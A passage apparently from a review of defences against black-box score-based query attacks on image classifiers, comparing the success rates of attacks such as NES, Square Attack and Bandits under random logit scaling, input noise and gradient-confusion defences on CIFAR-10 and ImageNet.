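| Square Attack | 100%, 79.0%, 43.1% | 100%, 75.5%, 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100%, 60.3%, 17.9% | 100%, 52.2%, 21.4% |

NES had the highest success rate under both defences on both networks. Bandits, another gradient estimator, did worst on CIFAR-10, and the two combinatorial searches fell between them. The gap between NES and Bandits was larger than any gap between the two families of attack.

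The stored minimum probably explains much of the searches' trouble. Suppose the true margin is 5 and one query draws a factor of 20, so the attacker records 100. A better image with a margin of 4 beats that record only if its own factor is below 25, which has a probability of about 2.5%. The search therefore almost stops making progress, though it can still succeed by luck because the label remains correct. In one test, Square Attack's success rate was 44.5% after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries.

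NES keeps changing the image whatever scores it receives. Its success may depend little on its gradient estimates, since the random factor changes the scores far more than its small probes do. Random changes of up to 0.05 to every pixel value are enough to fool some undefended networks, and NES tries many such changes.

Scaling doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas input noise of 0.02 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with scaling factors up to 10, and to 4.5% with either scaling factors up to 1,000 or input noise of 0.02.

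An attacker who knows about the scaling can average it out, but this takes many more queries. With 100 queries per comparison, Square Attack's success rate on the same network rose to between 72% and 74%. The paper didn't test averaging with any of the gradient estimators.

### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, from October 2026, describes the third defence, which uses the defender's access to the network to compute the true gradient of the margin for each query. It then looks for altered probabilities whose apparent gradient points in a different direction. It keeps the winning label and limits the total change in the probabilities to a nominal 0.5. On ImageNet it alters the probabilities of only 20 of the 1,000 classes to save time.

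The main tests allowed 1,000 queries per image, and the attackers were unaware of the defence. The table gives success rates without and with the defence, using ε = 0.05 for the ℓ∞ attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.0%, 28.1% | 76.5%, 21.9% |
| Square Attack, ℓ∞ | 99.4%, 30.7% | 97.9%, 33.8% |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 99.0%, 14.5% | –, 21.4% |
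| BruSLe, ℓ0 | 79.8%, 38.6% | – |

On CIFAR-10, Bandits and Square Attack kept nearly equal shares of their original success, while SignHunter lost much more. Bandits is the only gradient estimator in these tests, so they provide little evidence about NES.

The paper's theory predicts that gradient estimation slows down when the angle between the true and apparent gradients exceeds 90°. For a search with small random moves, it predicts that the share of wrong decisions is at least this angle divided by 180°.

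The measured angles are smaller than the first result requires. They averaged about 25° to 28° over ten Square Attack runs on CIFAR-10. At those angles, a search with small moves would decide wrongly about 15% of the time, and an estimator that followed the apparent gradient would still reduce the true margin. Angles on ImageNet were often near 50°, still below 90°. The defence greatly reduced attack success in the experiments, but these angles alone don't explain such large drops.

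Accuracy on ordinary images didn't change. The total change in the probabilities averaged 0.58 on ImageNet, more than the nominal limit, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after optimising them. The average was 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The paper measures this distortion but not calibration. Computing the gradients adds about 15% to the time per query.

Because the defence is deterministic, an attacker gains nothing by averaging repeated answers. The paper also reports results for two adapted versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16 and treats the better result, 30.1%, as the worst case. The ordinary version reached 33.8% on the same kind of network. The adaptations therefore seem to have made the attack weaker, and they don't show how well the defence would resist an attack designed for it.

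### Neither family is consistently sturdier

Results under other distance measures vary as much as those under ℓ∞. In the *Random Logit Scaling* tests on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 5, ZO-SignSGD, Bandits and Square Attack each succeeded on more than 96% of images without a defence. With input noise of 0.02, their success rates fell to 91.5%, 73.7% and 27.8% respectively. With random scaling, the rates were 66.2%, 65.8% and 12.3%. The two gradient estimators were therefore more robust than Square Attack in this setting.

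Input noise barely affected the sparse attack BruSLe on CIFAR-10. When it could change ten pixels, its success rate fell only from 99.1% to 96.9%. Each of its moves changes a few pixels by a large amount, so the effect on the score is easy to distinguish from the noise. Random scaling, however, reduced its success rate to 54.1%.

An attack's settings can matter more than its family. Against input noise of 0.02 on CIFAR-10, NES succeeded on 52% of images in Qin and colleagues' untuned test, 88% in *Random Logit Scaling* and 95% after tuning, although the networks also differed. The adapted attacks in the three 2026 papers all build on Square Attack, so it is unclear how much a gradient estimator could gain by adapting to the newer defences.
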